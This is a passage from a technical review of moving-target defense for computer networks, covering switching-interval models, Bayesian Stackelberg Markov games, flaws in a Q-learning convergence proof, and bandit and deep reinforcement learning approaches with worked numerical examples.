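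When the condition fails, the cost keeps falling as the interval grows, so the interval of 2.6 is just the upper limit and not a recommended schedule. A limit of 26 would have produced an interval of 26. Li and colleagues justify having a limit by saying that without one, the system would eventually be compromised and stay that way. But the system is already close to that state at 2.6. If an attack takes 0.1 units on average and works on the running configuration, the attacker has control 96 percent of the time.

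The value of 0.3 also depends on treating an exploitability score as an attack speed. The score rates how easy a flaw is to use. A flaw with a score of 10 does not necessarily take a tenth of a time unit to exploit, or half as long as a flaw with a score of 5. If every attack took ten times as long, and the limits on the interval were also ten times as long, each switch would protect the system for ten times as long at the same switching cost. The intervals would then reach their limit only when α was about 3, which is outside the tested range. A defender needs measured attack times and real switching costs to know which case applies.

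### What the attacker knows and remembers

Both models assume the worst case, in which the attacker always learns which configuration ran last. Since τ_i depends only on that configuration, the attacker also knows when the current interval will end. The models therefore overstate the risk of keeping the same configuration when the attacker knows only the overall odds of each configuration.

Assuming a myopic attacker is less restrictive than it sounds, because an attacker in these models gains nothing by planning ahead as long as each interval has a new attack time. Li and Zheng, in *Robust Moving Target Defense against Unknown Attacks*, use similar reasoning to reduce a later version of the game to a problem with a single decision-maker. They also prove that an attacker who departs from the best reply can't make the defender lose more than the model predicts. Their proof requires the attacker's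 gain to equal the defender's loss from attacks, which is true in the 2019 model but not in the 2020 one, which scores the two sides differently.

The assumption of fresh attack times is harder to justify. The long-run average covers an unlimited future, in which a persistent attacker meets each of the four configurations repeatedly. An attacker who has already written an exploit for Python with PostgreSQL will need less time when that configuration runs again. An attacker who plans ahead could also spend one interval preparing an exploit for a configuration that isn't running yet. Jones and colleagues allow for an attacker who gets faster with experience, but their model doesn't include choosing the next configuration.

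### One choice per interval

The most serious problem is that the attacker chooses only once per interval, so an attacker who chooses wrongly gains nothing until the next switch. The earlier model of Feng and colleagues had the same problem.

Suppose a system has four equally strong configurations and the defender chooses among them with equal probability. Each configuration is vulnerable to a different attack, which is memoryless and takes 10 hours of work on average if that configuration is running. A compromise causes a loss of 100 per hour. An attacker who doesn't know which configuration is running can divide the time equally among the four attacks and will then need 40 hours on average. The table compares the loss from this attacker with the loss under the models' rule.

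| Interval | Loss per hour, one choice per interval | Loss per hour, time divided among four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 hours | 9 | 12 |
| 40 hours | 19 | 37 |
| 100 hours | 23 | 63 |
| No switching | 25 | 100 |

With short intervals, the two attackers do equally well because there is little time to try again. With long intervals, the one-choice rule understates the loss by up to a factor of four, which is the number of configurations. If the attacker can run all four attacks at once, the loss is higher still, at 37 per hour even with a 10-hour interval.

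The rule also distorts the decision whether to switch at all. Let L be the loss rate, μ the mean attack time and n the number of configurations. Suppose every switch costs the same, including one that restores the running configuration. If the attacker gets one choice, switching is worthwhile only when it costs less than Lμ/n, because the attacker is usually locked out anyway. If the attacker divides the time, the limit is nLμ, because each switch removes an attacker who would need nμ hours to get back in. In the example, these limits are 250 and 4,000.

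With a switching cost of 250, the defender's best choice in the one-choice model is therefore never to switch, with a predicted loss of 25 per hour. But an attacker who keeps trying would eventually get in and stay, which would raise the loss to 100 per hour. Switching every 16 hours would keep the total to about 33 per hour.

This affects the published results of the 2019 simulations, where the equal-probability rule could have a best interval below the maximum only if the average switching cost was less than the shortest mean attack time divided by the number of configurations. In the first test, that limit was never above 0.4, while the average switching cost was about 0.75. The gap was even wider in the other two tests. The rule must therefore have chosen the longest interval, 5, in practically every trial, more because of the one-choice assumption than because of security.

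The web application has the same problem. For α between about 0.3 and 0.9, the Markov strategy switches between the two PostgreSQL configurations every 2.6 time units. Suppose an attacker has one exploit for PHP and another for Python, each taking 0.1 time units on average, and a 50 percent chance of picking the right one. With one choice per interval, the attacker has control 48 percent of the time, but alternating quickly between the exploits would raise that to 92 percent.

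The attacker's behavior can even change whether moving is better than staying. In the example that opened this section, the coin toss every 4.7 hours had a cost of 18.6 per hour, compared with 19.3 for restoring one configuration every 2.1 hours. Against an attacker who divides the time between the two configurations, the coin toss has a cost of 19.4 per hour and is no longer the better choice.

The conversion to equal steps and the value iteration would still work with a better model of the attacker, since they use only the expected loss for each choice of interval and probabilities. The calculation of that loss would have to change, and so would the simple rule for the probabilities. Until the attacker model is improved, the models are most reliable when the best interval is short compared with the time an attacker needs to try a second attack.

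## Planning for several kinds of attacker: Bayesian Stackelberg Markov games

In the models that let the defender choose the interval, an attack never affects which configuration comes next. But in a network, an attack often changes the situation, because an intruder who controls one machine can use it to reach another. A Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game allows for this and for several types of attacker who plan ahead, but it doesn't let the defender choose the interval. Sengupta and Kambhampati proposed it as a common framework for moving-target defense, along with an algorithm that learns the defender's strategy by trial and error.

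### The parts of the game

| Part | Meaning | In the web application |
|---|---|---|
| Players P | One defender and several types of attacker | Three types |
| States S | The situations in which the players act | The four configurations |
| Type probabilities Θ | The chance θ_i(s) of facing type i in state s | 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50 in every state |
| Actions A | What each player can do in each state | The defender picks any configuration, including the current one, and each attacker type picks one of its attacks |
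| Transitions τ | The chance of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The chosen configuration comes next |
| Rewards U | What each player gains or loses in one period | Attack damage and switching costs |
| Discount factors γ | The weight on the next period compared with this one, equal for all players | 0.8 |

Here τ stands for transition probabilities, not for the switching interval.

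The defender commits to a policy x, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Every type of attacker knows x. Once x is fixed, each type faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so it has a best policy that never randomises. Let q_i(s) be the attack that type i uses in state s. The defender's expected total reward from state s onwards is then

**V(s) = Σ_i θ_i(s) · Σ_d x(d | s) · [ U(s, d, q_i(s)) + γ · Σ_s′ τ(s′ | s, d, q_i(s)) · V(s′) ].**

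Sengupta and Kambhampati look for the strong Stackelberg equilibrium of this game, with V as the defender's payoff.

The type probabilities can differ between states. For example, running PHP could attract more attackers who know PHP. But the defender never updates the probabilities from experience. In the web application, the defender still puts the chance of facing a database hacker at 0.35 after a long run of attacks on the database. Sengupta and Kambhampati recommend updating the probabilities if the defender can observe real attackers. Modeling this fully would make the defender's beliefs part of the state, and they chose fixed probabilities partly to avoid that complication.

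### A clock that never changes

All periods have the same length, so the defender can influence how often the system switches only through p, the probability of keeping the current configuration at each tick. A configuration stays up for 1/(1 − p) ticks on average. At p = 0.9 the average is 10 ticks, but about 12 percent of stays last more than 20. Such long stays help an attacker who builds up progress, as the three-stage attack showed earlier.

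In the web application, an attack also succeeds or fails within a single tick, so the attacker has no progress to lose. A modeller could add the attacker's progress and the time since the last switch to the state. With 24 hourly ticks and four configurations, adding the time alone would increase the number of states from 4 to 96.

The length of a tick also changes what the discount factor means. At 0.8 per hourly tick, a loss a day away counts for less than half a percent of a loss now, so the defender would hardly ever make a switch whose benefits take a day to appear. A defender who shortens the tick should therefore raise the discount factor as well.

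### Two ways to represent switching cost

In the main experiment, the simulator subtracts a switching cost from the defender's reward. The state includes the running configuration, so the defender can take the switching cost of each move into account. This was not possible with the 2017 strategy, which drew each configuration independently of the one before.

In another version, Sengupta and Kambhampati leave out the penalty and make switches with higher costs more likely to fail. They assume the defender starts a switch, watches for lost packets or slower responses, and abandons the switch if these pass a threshold. The system then stays in its old configuration until the next tick. Their simulator uses the existing switching costs to set the chance of failure and doesn't measure packets or delays.

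The two versions can lead to very different policies. Suppose the defender wants to move half the time, a failed attempt does no harm, and the attack hits whichever configuration is running afterwards. If 40 percent of attempts fail, the defender can still move half the time by attempting a move in five ticks out of six. Failures matter only when more than half of attempts fail, because the defender then can't move often enough. A penalty makes every move less attractive, including successful ones, so it is the better choice when a successful switch still uses staff time or money. The failure version suits a system that can safely abandon a switch halfway.

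### How the defender learns

The algorithm, Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning, keeps a table of Q-values for the defender and another for each type of attacker. A Q-value estimates a player's total reward if the two sides take a particular pair of actions now and follow their current policies afterwards. The defender starts with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability, and then repeats these steps:

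1. Pick a starting state.
2. Draw a type of attacker from the type probabilities for the current state s.
3. Choose an action for each side, usually from the current policies but sometimes at random, to explore.
4. Give both actions to the simulator, which returns each side's reward r and the next state s′.
5. Update the defender's Q-value for this pair of actions: Q ← (1 − α) · Q + α · [r + γ · V(s′)].
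6. Update the attacker's Q-value in the same way, using the attacker's own reward and value.
7. Treat the Q-values in state s as the payoffs of a one-shot Bayesian Stackelberg game and solve it. The solution gives the defender's new odds in s, each type's new reply and everyone's new values.
8. Continue from s′ until the episode ends, then start another.

The learning rate α, which is unrelated to the earlier weight on switching costs, controls how far each result moves the old estimate.

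Consider the two configurations from the first example, where a break-in to A costs the defender 12 and gains the attacker 2, and a break-in to B costs 3 and gains 1. There is no switching cost. Partway through learning, the Q-values in one state might be as follows, with the defender's first in each cell:

| | Attacker uses the tool for A | Attacker uses the tool for B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender chooses A | −15, 4 | −8, 2.4 |
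| Defender chooses B | −8, 2.4 | −11, 3.4 |

Suppose the defender now chooses A and the attacker uses the tool for A. The rewards are −12 and 2, and the current estimates for the next state are −10 and 3. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.8, the two Q-values in the top left cell become

- Defender: 0.9 × (−15) + 0.1 × (−12 + 0.8 × (−10)) = −15.5
- Attacker: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.8 × 3) = 4.04

Solving the one-shot game again lowers the probability of A from 0.385 to 0.379, where the attacker's two tools now look equally good.

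The correct probability is one third, so the learned value of 0.379 is still too high. At that value, a well-informed attacker prefers the tool for A, and the defender loses about 4.5 per tick instead of 2. A defender who uses learned odds should therefore leave a margin on the safe side of the tie, like the 0.33 in the first example.

Step 7 is the slowest because it solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game, an NP-hard problem, after every update. The game must include every type of attacker, even though only one has just acted, because a change in the defender's odds may change the other types' best attacks. With the 351 attacks in the web application, a mixed-integer program still took less than a second.

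Learning from real attackers would require far too many attacks, so Sengupta and Kambhampati simulate them. Their learner isn't given the rules of the game, but the simulator needs those rules to produce rewards. In both tests, the rewards come from published scores for known flaws and from costs set in earlier studies. The algorithm therefore can't learn that a switch costs more than the experts thought, or that an exploit usually fails, unless someone connects it to a working system. Sengupta and Kambhampati describe a set-up for this in which one virtual machine runs the current configuration while another starts the next, but they leave it to future work.

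### Results for the web application

Sengupta and Kambhampati ran six trials on the web application and compared their method with four others. The uniform draw and the 2017 strategy are static, meaning the defender chooses the odds in advance. Bayesian EXP-Q learning comes from research on choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, and doesn't account for an opponent who adapts. Bayesian Nash Q-learning computes a Nash equilibrium in each state instead of a Stackelberg equilibrium.

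| Method | Average time per trial | Compared with Stackelberg Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 84 seconds (static policies) | Worse in all four states |
| 2017 strategy | 84 seconds (static policies) | Worse in the two states it uses |
| Bayesian EXP-Q | 225 seconds | Worse in two states, tied in two |
| Bayesian Nash Q | Over 3,600 seconds | Too slow to compare |
| Stackelberg Q-learning | 151 seconds | – |

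The 2017 strategy uses only states s₂ and s₃, so its trials started there. EXP-Q did badly in the same two states. Sengupta and Kambhampati explain that whenever EXP-Q began to favour a good configuration, the attacker switched to an attack that made it look bad, and EXP-Q moved on to another. An attacker can exploit this cycle indefinitely. Even the uniform draw earned more, because it has no preference to exploit. In s₀ and s₁, EXP-Q also learned an optimal strategy.

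Sengupta and Kambhampati report that their method's reward in s₂ and s₃ came close to zero, the most a defender can earn in this game. This is hard to reconcile with the original data from the 2017 study, where even with the most secure odds the defender lost 3.25 per period, or about 16 in total at a discount factor of 0.8. The reported rewards may use a different scale, or the simulated attackers may not have found their most damaging attacks. In one trial, the reward in s₁ fell near the 70th episode, which Sengupta and Kambhampati attribute to two types of attacker discovering powerful attacks. Other powerful attacks may have remained undiscovered when the trials ended.

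When switches with high switching costs could fail, Stackelberg Q-learning again received more reward than the uniform draw over six trials. It beat EXP-Q in all four states except s₁, by a wide margin in s₀ and s₂. The comparison excluded the 2017 strategy because a failed switch could leave the system in a configuration that strategy does not cover.

### Moving intrusion detectors around a cloud network

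In the other test, the defender decides where to place intrusion detectors in a cloud network. The state is now the attacker's position. The attacker starts with ordinary user access to a directory server and wins by gaining administrator access to a file server. At each tick, the attacker tries an exploit and the defender runs one detector or none. Network detectors use bandwidth, and server detectors use memory and processing power. If the detector catches the exploit, the defender earns a reward that depends on how much effort the exploit took. Otherwise, the attacker gains the exploited flaw's score and advances.

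The test has only one type of attacker, so it doesn't use the Bayesian part of the framework. The state also doesn't record which detector ran last, so the defender can switch detectors at every tick without penalty. The game is useful for studying an attacker who plans several steps ahead, but it doesn't show how often to switch detectors when switching carries a penalty.

Over ten trials of 100 episodes each, Stackelberg Q-learning beat the uniform draw and EXP-Q in at least one of the three non-terminal states. EXP-Q earned consistently low rewards in s₁ and s₂. Nash Q-learning was fast enough to run on this smaller game and did about as well as the Stackelberg method, falling slightly behind only in s₁. The close result is unsurprising because every strong Stackelberg equilibrium in this game is also a Nash equilibrium. Sengupta and Kambhampati attribute the small gap to the game having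 several Nash equilibria, since the Nash method can settle on a worse one.

### A gap in the convergence proof

Sengupta and Kambhampati claim that their algorithm always converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Their proof depends on showing that the update is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different sets of Q-values reduces the gap between them to at most γ times its original size. Repeating such an update leads to the same answer from any starting point.

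The proof assumes that an attacker who faces the same odds replies in the same way under both sets of Q-values. But the attacker picks whichever attack has the higher Q-value in its own table, so a tiny difference between two tables can change the reply. Suppose every configuration has the same two flaws. The attacker gains 1 from exploiting either, but the defender loses 3 from the first and 12 from the second. The attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, so the defender loses 3. If the attacker's Q-value for the more damaging attack rises by 0.001, the defender loses 12. With γ at 0.8, one update turns a gap of 0.001 between the tables into a gap of 7.2, whereas a contraction would allow at most 0.0008.

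The part of the proof about the attackers has another error. It sets each attacker's value to the most that attacker could get from any x, but the defender chooses x to benefit itself.

A hardness result also suggests that the proof cannot be corrected to cover all games. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) proves that finding the best stationary commitment, one whose odds depend only on the present state, is NP-hard for every positive discount factor, even against one type of attacker. With one type, each one-shot game can be solved in polynomial time. If the update were a contraction towards the equilibrium, a modest number of rounds would therefore solve the whole game. That would be a fast method for an NP-hard problem, and few computer scientists believe one exists.

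### A game in which the values never settle

Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, constructed a small game in which solving each state separately goes wrong. In security terms, the game could describe an intruder who is already inside a system. The defender can force the intruder out or tolerate the intrusion, and the intruder can linger or leave. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell:

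| | Intruder lingers | Intruder leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Force out | −1, −2, then the intruder is gone | −2, −2, then the intruder is gone |
| Tolerate | 0, 1, and the intruder is still inside | 1, 1, then the intruder is gone |

Once the intruder is gone, the defender earns 2 per period and the intruder earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.8, as in the experiments above, those future earnings are worth 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 to the defender.

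Value iteration gives these results for the state with the intruder inside:

| Round | What happens | Defender's value | Intruder's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defender tolerates, intruder leaves | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | Defender tolerates, intruder lingers | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | Defender forces the intruder out | 7 | −2 |
| 4 | Defender tolerates, intruder leaves | 9 | 1 |

Lingering looks worthwhile in round 2 because the intruder's value from round 1 is positive. By round 3, tolerating an intruder who lingers is worth only 0.8 × 7.2 = 5.76 to the defender, so forcing the intruder out is better. That makes the intruder's value negative, so by round 4 the intruder would rather leave. The same three results repeat forever. Q-learning's smaller steps would smooth out the jumps, but no set of values in this game stays the same after an update.

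The defender does have a good stationary commitment, which is to force the intruder out with probability one third in every period. The intruder's expected gain is then zero whether they linger or leave at once. The tie is broken in the defender's favour, so the intruder leaves, and the defender's total value is 8. The commitment works because it makes future lingering less attractive. Value iteration does not account for this effect because it holds future values fixed while choosing the current probability.

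When the defender's discount factor is between one fifth and one third, the values do settle, but on a policy worse than the best stationary commitment. At one quarter, for instance, the defender gets 0 from the state with the intruder inside, compared with about 0.67 under that commitment. Below one fifth, no stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium exists, because the best commitment depends on whether the intruder starts inside or outside.

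This contradicts a lemma that Sengupta and Kambhampati rely on, that a policy is an equilibrium of the whole game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every state. The problem also affects other learning methods that treat the Q-values in each state as the payoffs of a one-shot Stackelberg game. *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2024) describes one by Zhang and colleagues.

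### When the defender needs a memory

Even the best stationary policy can be a poor commitment for the leader. In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) withdrew their theorem that a stationary policy is always good enough for the leader. Sengupta and Kambhampati cite this paper in the proof of their first lemma, where they assume the defender's policy is stationary.

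Vincent Conitzer provided the counterexample, simplified here with round numbers. In the first period, the attacker can launch an attack that gains the attacker 1 and loses the defender 100. In the second and final period, only the defender acts, and can impose a penalty of 100 on the attacker without losing anything. A stationary defender must impose the penalty with the same probability whether or not there was an attack, so the penalty gives the attacker no reason to hold back. A defender who commits to imposing the penalty only after an attack deters the attack and loses nothing. Increasing the damage from the attack increases the stationary defender's loss by the same amount, so there is no limit to how much a defender can lose by having no memory.

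Adding the attacker's last action to the state would solve the problem in this example, but in a larger game the defender might have to remember much more. Letchford and colleagues show that finding the best commitment remains NP-hard when the defender remembers any fixed number of past periods. It is still NP-hard with unlimited memory, unless the defender can also send the attacker signals about coming moves. With both unlimited memory and signals, a modified version of an earlier algorithm can approximate the best commitment as closely as desired in polynomial time. Such signals make sense between trading partners, but few defenders would want to send them to an attacker.

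### Zero-sum games and the web application

These problems disappear in zero-sum games. The attacker's best reply is always the attack that hurts the defender most, and attacks that are tied for the attacker cause the defender equal losses, so a small change in the attacker's Q-values can't cause a large jump in the defender's loss. Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald (2022) prove in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* that stationary equilibria exist in this case and that value iteration finds them in polynomial time. A threat to punish past attacks also has no value, because anything that hurts the attacker helps the defender, who would do it anyway.

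In the web application, as in the model of Li and colleagues, the attack has no effect on which configuration comes next, so a myopic attacker already makes the best reply to a stationary defender. Bucarey and colleagues prove that value iteration converges to a stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium whenever the leader alone controls the next state or the follower cares only about the present. Their proof covers a single attacker, but the reasoning extends to several types because each type's best attack still depends only on the defender's switching probabilities in the current state. The reasoning also covers switches that fail at random, as long as the attacker can't cause the failures.

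So Sengupta and Kambhampati's target exists for this game, and a defender who knows the payoffs can calculate it without Q-learning. If the worst possible loss in one period is 20 (10 from an attack and 10 from a switch), Bucarey and colleagues' error bound guarantees an error below 0.1 after 35 rounds. Each round requires solving a one-shot game for each of the four configurations, for a total of 140 games.

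Even here, Q-learning can make the wrong attack look best until its estimates agree, because each attack's Q-value includes a separate estimate of the same future rewards. The defender could avoid this by recording only the attacker's immediate reward. In the simulator, that reward depends only on the attack and the new configuration, so trying each of the 351 attacks once on each of the four configurations would determine every entry in the table in 1,404 trials.

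Convergence to the best stationary policy doesn't rule out a better policy with memory. In Conitzer's example, neither player's actions affect the next state, yet the defender gains from a threat. Whether threats could help in the web application depends on the attacker's rewards. In the 2017 study, the two sides value attacks differently, but in the supplement to the 2020 paper, the attacker gains the same impact score that the defender loses. The game is then zero-sum apart from the switching costs, which the attacker can't influence, and the defender gains nothing from memory.

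The intrusion-detector game meets neither exception, because the attacker's success determines the next state and the two sides score the same exploit differently. The algorithm still did well in that test, so it can work without a guarantee, at least in a game with three active states. On a larger network, a defender should check that the values have stopped changing, then separately calculate the attacker's best reply to the policy and test the policy against it.

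### Two faster methods from 2026

*Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* avoids searching for an equilibrium. In its repeated game, the defender protects one of K targets in each period and the attacker attacks one. The defender's probability of protecting each target depends on the outcome of the previous period. With suitable probabilities, the defender can force the two sides' long-run average payoffs, u_D and u_A, to satisfy a·u_D + b·u_A + c = 0, whatever the attacker does. The defender picks feasible values of a, b and c so that the attacker's best point on this line is also good for the defender.

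The strategy is never better for the defender than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, but it can be equally good if the payoffs meet certain conditions. The time to compute it grows as K³, while the time to compute the equilibrium grows as 2^(K³) in the worst case. The difference may be smaller in practice, since solvers often finish much sooner than the worst case. The defender can use the strategy to punish a recent attack, as Conitzer's example requires, but only if the defender notices which target the attacker chose. The strategy assumes a single type of attacker, so it doesn't replace the Bayesian model when the defender is unsure who is attacking.

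Tian and colleagues address systems whose state has thousands of continuous variables, such as the voltages in a power grid. An intruder usually enters through a few points, and the defender can reconfigure only a few components at a time. Their method uses these limits to compress the neural network that estimates the value of each state. If the state has n variables and the compressed form has rank r, the computation per step falls by a factor of roughly n/r². With 10,000 variables and a rank of 10, the factor would be about 100. On a simulated power system, the method removed 94 percent of the network's parameters and reduced the defender's utility by 2.3 percent.

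Tian and colleagues prove that the estimates come within a fixed distance of the true values. Their game is zero-sum and both sides move at the same time, so the update is a contraction and a small change in the estimates can't make the defender's value jump. The remaining error is at most the one-step error divided by 1 − γ, or five times the one-step error when γ is 0.8. With shorter time steps, γ has to be closer to 1 to give the same weight to tomorrow's losses, which loosens the bound. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 100 times the one-step error.

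## Estimating the inputs and testing a schedule

A tight error bound means an algorithm has solved its game accurately, but the schedule can still be wrong if the numbers in the game don't match the real system. A defender needs five inputs to calculate a switching interval, and the published models mostly used substitutes for them.

| Input | What the models used | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
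| Distribution of attack times | Exploitability scores of known flaws | Any measure of time |
| Loss from a break-in | Impact scores of known flaws | What the system is worth to its owner |
| Switching cost for each pair of configurations | How different the two configurations are | Downtime, staff time and failed switches |
| Types of attacker and their probabilities | Fixed estimates | Attackers nobody thought of |
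| Completeness of the reset | Usually a full reset | Knowledge and exploits that survive a switch |

### Scores in place of measurements

An exploitability score reflects circumstances such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether they must log in first. It doesn't measure how long an attack takes, but Li and colleagues used it as an attack rate. In their 2022 work on unknown attacks, Li and Zheng instead divided the score by ten and used the result as the chance of success in one time step. Neither conversion is based on timed attacks. Doubling a flaw's score from 5 to 10 halves the attack time in the first model, while in the second it raises the chance of success in each time step from 50% to 100%.

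The second conversion also depends on the version of the scoring system. Li and Zheng treat exploitability as a 0-to-10 score but take their scores from version 3.0, where the maximum is 3.9, so no real flaw could have more than a 39 percent chance per step. They also average the scores of all matching flaws, although an attacker would choose the best one available.

Impact scores have a different weakness. They rate the harm to the affected software, so a flaw gets the same score on a test server as on a payment system. Sengupta and Kambhampati would have preferred to send real attacks to a running application, but building attacks for more than 300 flaws was outside the scope of their work. They add that a real attack might show only whether it succeeded, which would count trivial and serious break-ins the same.

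Their proposed set-up with two virtual machines could also measure switching costs by recording how long the new configuration takes to start, how many packets the system drops and what extra resources it uses. Sengupta and Kambhampati call this measurement "beyond the present scope of our paper" and instead assign higher costs to switches between configurations that differ more. But difference can be a poor guide to cost. A system can swap two very different versions of a program in seconds if both are on standby, while a minor database upgrade may require hours of copying.

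Li and Zheng chose their switching costs by hand, partly on the principle that a switch should cost much less than a successful attack. Whether switching is worthwhile depends on that comparison, so their choice largely determines the answer in advance.

### What a fourfold error does to the interval

With inputs this rough, an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of four. In the earlier example, the one-timer formula gave a best interval of 3.6 hours for a loss of 100 per hour, memoryless attacks that take 10 hours on average and a switching cost of 50. The table shows how much it matters if the defender misestimates either the average attack time or the switching cost.

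| True value | Best interval (hours) | Cost per hour at the best interval | Cost per hour at 3.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates correct | 3.6 | 30 | 30 |
| Switch costs 12.5 | 1.7 | 15 | 19 |
| Switch costs 200 | 8.2 | 56 | 72 |
| Attack takes 2.5 hours | 2.1 | 56 | 61 |
| Attack takes 40 hours | 6.7 | 15 | 18 |

A fourfold error changes the best interval by roughly a factor of two, as the square-root rule predicts, and using the wrong interval raises the total cost by 8 to 28 percent. A defender with low switching costs can tolerate this increase.

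Estimation errors are more dangerous when the switching cost is high, because they can change the decision from "switch" to "never switch". Switching is worthwhile only if its cost is less than the hourly loss times the mean attack time, a limit of 1,000 in this example. If the true switching cost is 300, the best plan is to switch every 11 hours, which keeps switching costs and attack losses to a total of 67 per hour. A defender who believes that attacks take 2.5 hours on average calculates a limit of 250, never switches and loses 100 per hour. Overestimating the switching cost by a factor of four also leads the defender never to switch.

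Errors in the other direction can cost more or less than this, depending on which input is wrong. If attacks take 2.5 hours but the defender assumes 10, switching every 11 hours costs 105 per hour, only slightly more than never switching. If a switch costs 1,200 but the defender assumes 300, the same schedule costs 149 per hour. A defender near the limit should therefore measure the switching cost first, which is also easier to measure than the attack time.

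A single fourfold error can reverse the decision if the true switching cost is more than a quarter of the limit. If the defender underestimates the attack time and overestimates the switching cost, both by a factor of four, the decision can reverse when the true cost is more than a sixteenth of the limit, which is 62.5 in this example.

### Learning from losses instead of forecasts

Some methods replace forecasts with experience. Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri (2023), in *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs*, treat the choice of configuration as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Their first algorithm, FPL-MTD, needs to know only the switching costs in advance, which they assume the defender can determine while testing the system. It keeps an estimate of the average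 reward from each configuration, where rewards run from −1 for the worst attack to 0 for no damage. In each round it works as follows:

1. With a small probability, 0.7 percent in the experiments, pick a configuration uniformly at random.
2. Otherwise, subtract a random amount from each estimate, subtract the cost of moving there from the current configuration, and deploy the configuration with the highest result.
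3. Observe the damage and update the estimate for the configuration that was running.

The update has to correct for uneven sampling. If a configuration had a one in ten chance of running, the algorithm multiplies its observed damage by ten to account for the rounds in which it didn't run. The exact chance is hard to calculate, so the algorithm repeats its random choice until the same configuration comes up again, and uses the number of repetitions to estimate the multiplier.

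The second algorithm, FPL-MaxMin, is for older systems with well-known flaws. It keeps an estimate for each pair of flaw and attacker type, scores each configuration by its worst flaw for each type, and weights the types by their probabilities. This cautious approach requires a list of flaws and the type probabilities in advance. After each round, the defender must also find out who attacked and which flaw they tried.

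Viswanathan and colleagues ran each method for 1,000 rounds on the web application with four configurations, against several kinds of attacker, and no method was consistently the best. The 2017 Bayesian Stackelberg strategy did poorly because it switched about 500 times, even though it had complete information about the payoffs. They then generated 20 larger problems, with 10 to 20 configurations, 3 to 6 attacker types and 500 to 800 flaws, on which both new algorithms performed about as well as the 2017 strategy. Against an attacker who always made the best reply to the defender's past choices, FPL-MTD's improvement over a uniform draw was 72 percent larger than that of S-Exp3, the best of the earlier methods that used equally little information.

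The researchers still generated the damage in these results from vulnerability scores. On a real system, the algorithms would learn from actual losses, but only those the defender could see. An intruder who copied data unnoticed would make a compromised configuration look safe. Li and colleagues assume that the defender gets no such feedback, because stealthy attackers are hard to detect.

FPL-MTD also compares a one-off switching cost with the gain from a single round. Suppose a move has a switching cost of 0.5 and would reduce damage by 0.1 per round. The reduction would offset the switching cost after five rounds. But with the settings used in the experiments, the random amounts outweigh the 0.4 difference in only about 1 percent of rounds. Viswanathan and colleagues notice a related problem at the start, when the estimates are all zero and switching costs dominate the choice. They suggest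 picking configurations at random more often then.

Neither algorithm has a useful theoretical guarantee. When each switch adds to the defender's loss and the attacker can react to earlier rounds, any algorithm can do worse than the best fixed configuration by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The defender must still decide how long a round lasts.

### Training against simulated attackers

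In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2019), the defender decides at every time step whether to act, so the timing can respond to what the attacker does. The attacker probes ten servers one at a time. A probe takes control of a server with probability 1 − e^(−0.05(ρ + 1)), where ρ is the number of earlier probes of that server, so each failed probe makes the next more likely to succeed. The defender can reimage a server (reinstall it from a clean copy), which removes the attacker and resets ρ to zero but takes the server offline for seven steps.

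Here the switching cost is the service lost during those seven steps, which a defender could measure directly. The assumption that reimaging resets the attacker's progress is harder to justify. An undisturbed attacker needs 5.6 probes on average to take a server, while one who has to start again after every probe needs 20.5. If the attacker remembers what earlier probes revealed, reimaging delays the next break-in by less than this difference.

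Training starts with a few simple policies for each side, such as reimaging the most heavily probed server every four steps. In each round, the program finds an equilibrium mixture of each side's policies, trains a neural network for each side to do as well as possible against the opponent's mixture, and adds the new policies to the lists. Training stops when neither side gains from a new policy. Eghtesad and colleagues report that training takes about six hours, after which the policy chooses an action in milliseconds.

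A defender who never reimaged scored 47.7 out of a maximum of about 100 against an attacker who concentrated on the most-probed servers, while the trained defender scored 87.8. When the penalty for each probe was cut to a quarter, the attacker's equilibrium score rose from about 47 to 63, while the defender's fell by only a point or two. Repeated runs from different starting rules gave similar scores, so the choice among several equilibria seems to matter little here.

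The defender doesn't need to know which servers the attacker controls, but in the baseline tests it sees every probe. The simulator also needs the success curve, the downtime, the penalty for each probe and both sides' goals, all of which the researchers assumed. They used a discount factor of 0.99 because with a more typical 0.9, the best policy may be never to act.

Li and Zheng try to reduce the damage from wrong assumptions about the attacker by training on many simulated attackers. They use meta-learning to find a policy that the defender can adapt quickly, rather than the best policy against a single attacker. In each of 100 training rounds, the program draws 20 attackers, improves a copy of the current policy against each one, and moves the original towards the improved copies. When a real attacker appears, the defender adjusts the policy using the losses from the first 100 time steps.

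They tested this on a web application with four configurations, two of which had a database that was immune to a database hacker. A policy trained only against a mainstream hacker did badly when the database hacker appeared. The meta-learned policies cut the loss substantially, even when training had used randomly generated attackers instead of the two in the test. Adapting one was also about ten times faster than training a policy from scratch.

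The best reply to the database hacker was to move to a protected configuration and stay there, so this part of the test measures the ability to find a safe configuration more than the ability to switch at the right rate. The method also assumes that the defender learns at the end of every step whether an attack succeeded and repairs the system at once. The attacker has a real opportunity at each of the 100 steps of adaptation, which take about four days if steps are hourly and more than three months if they are daily.

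### A test network with three intervals

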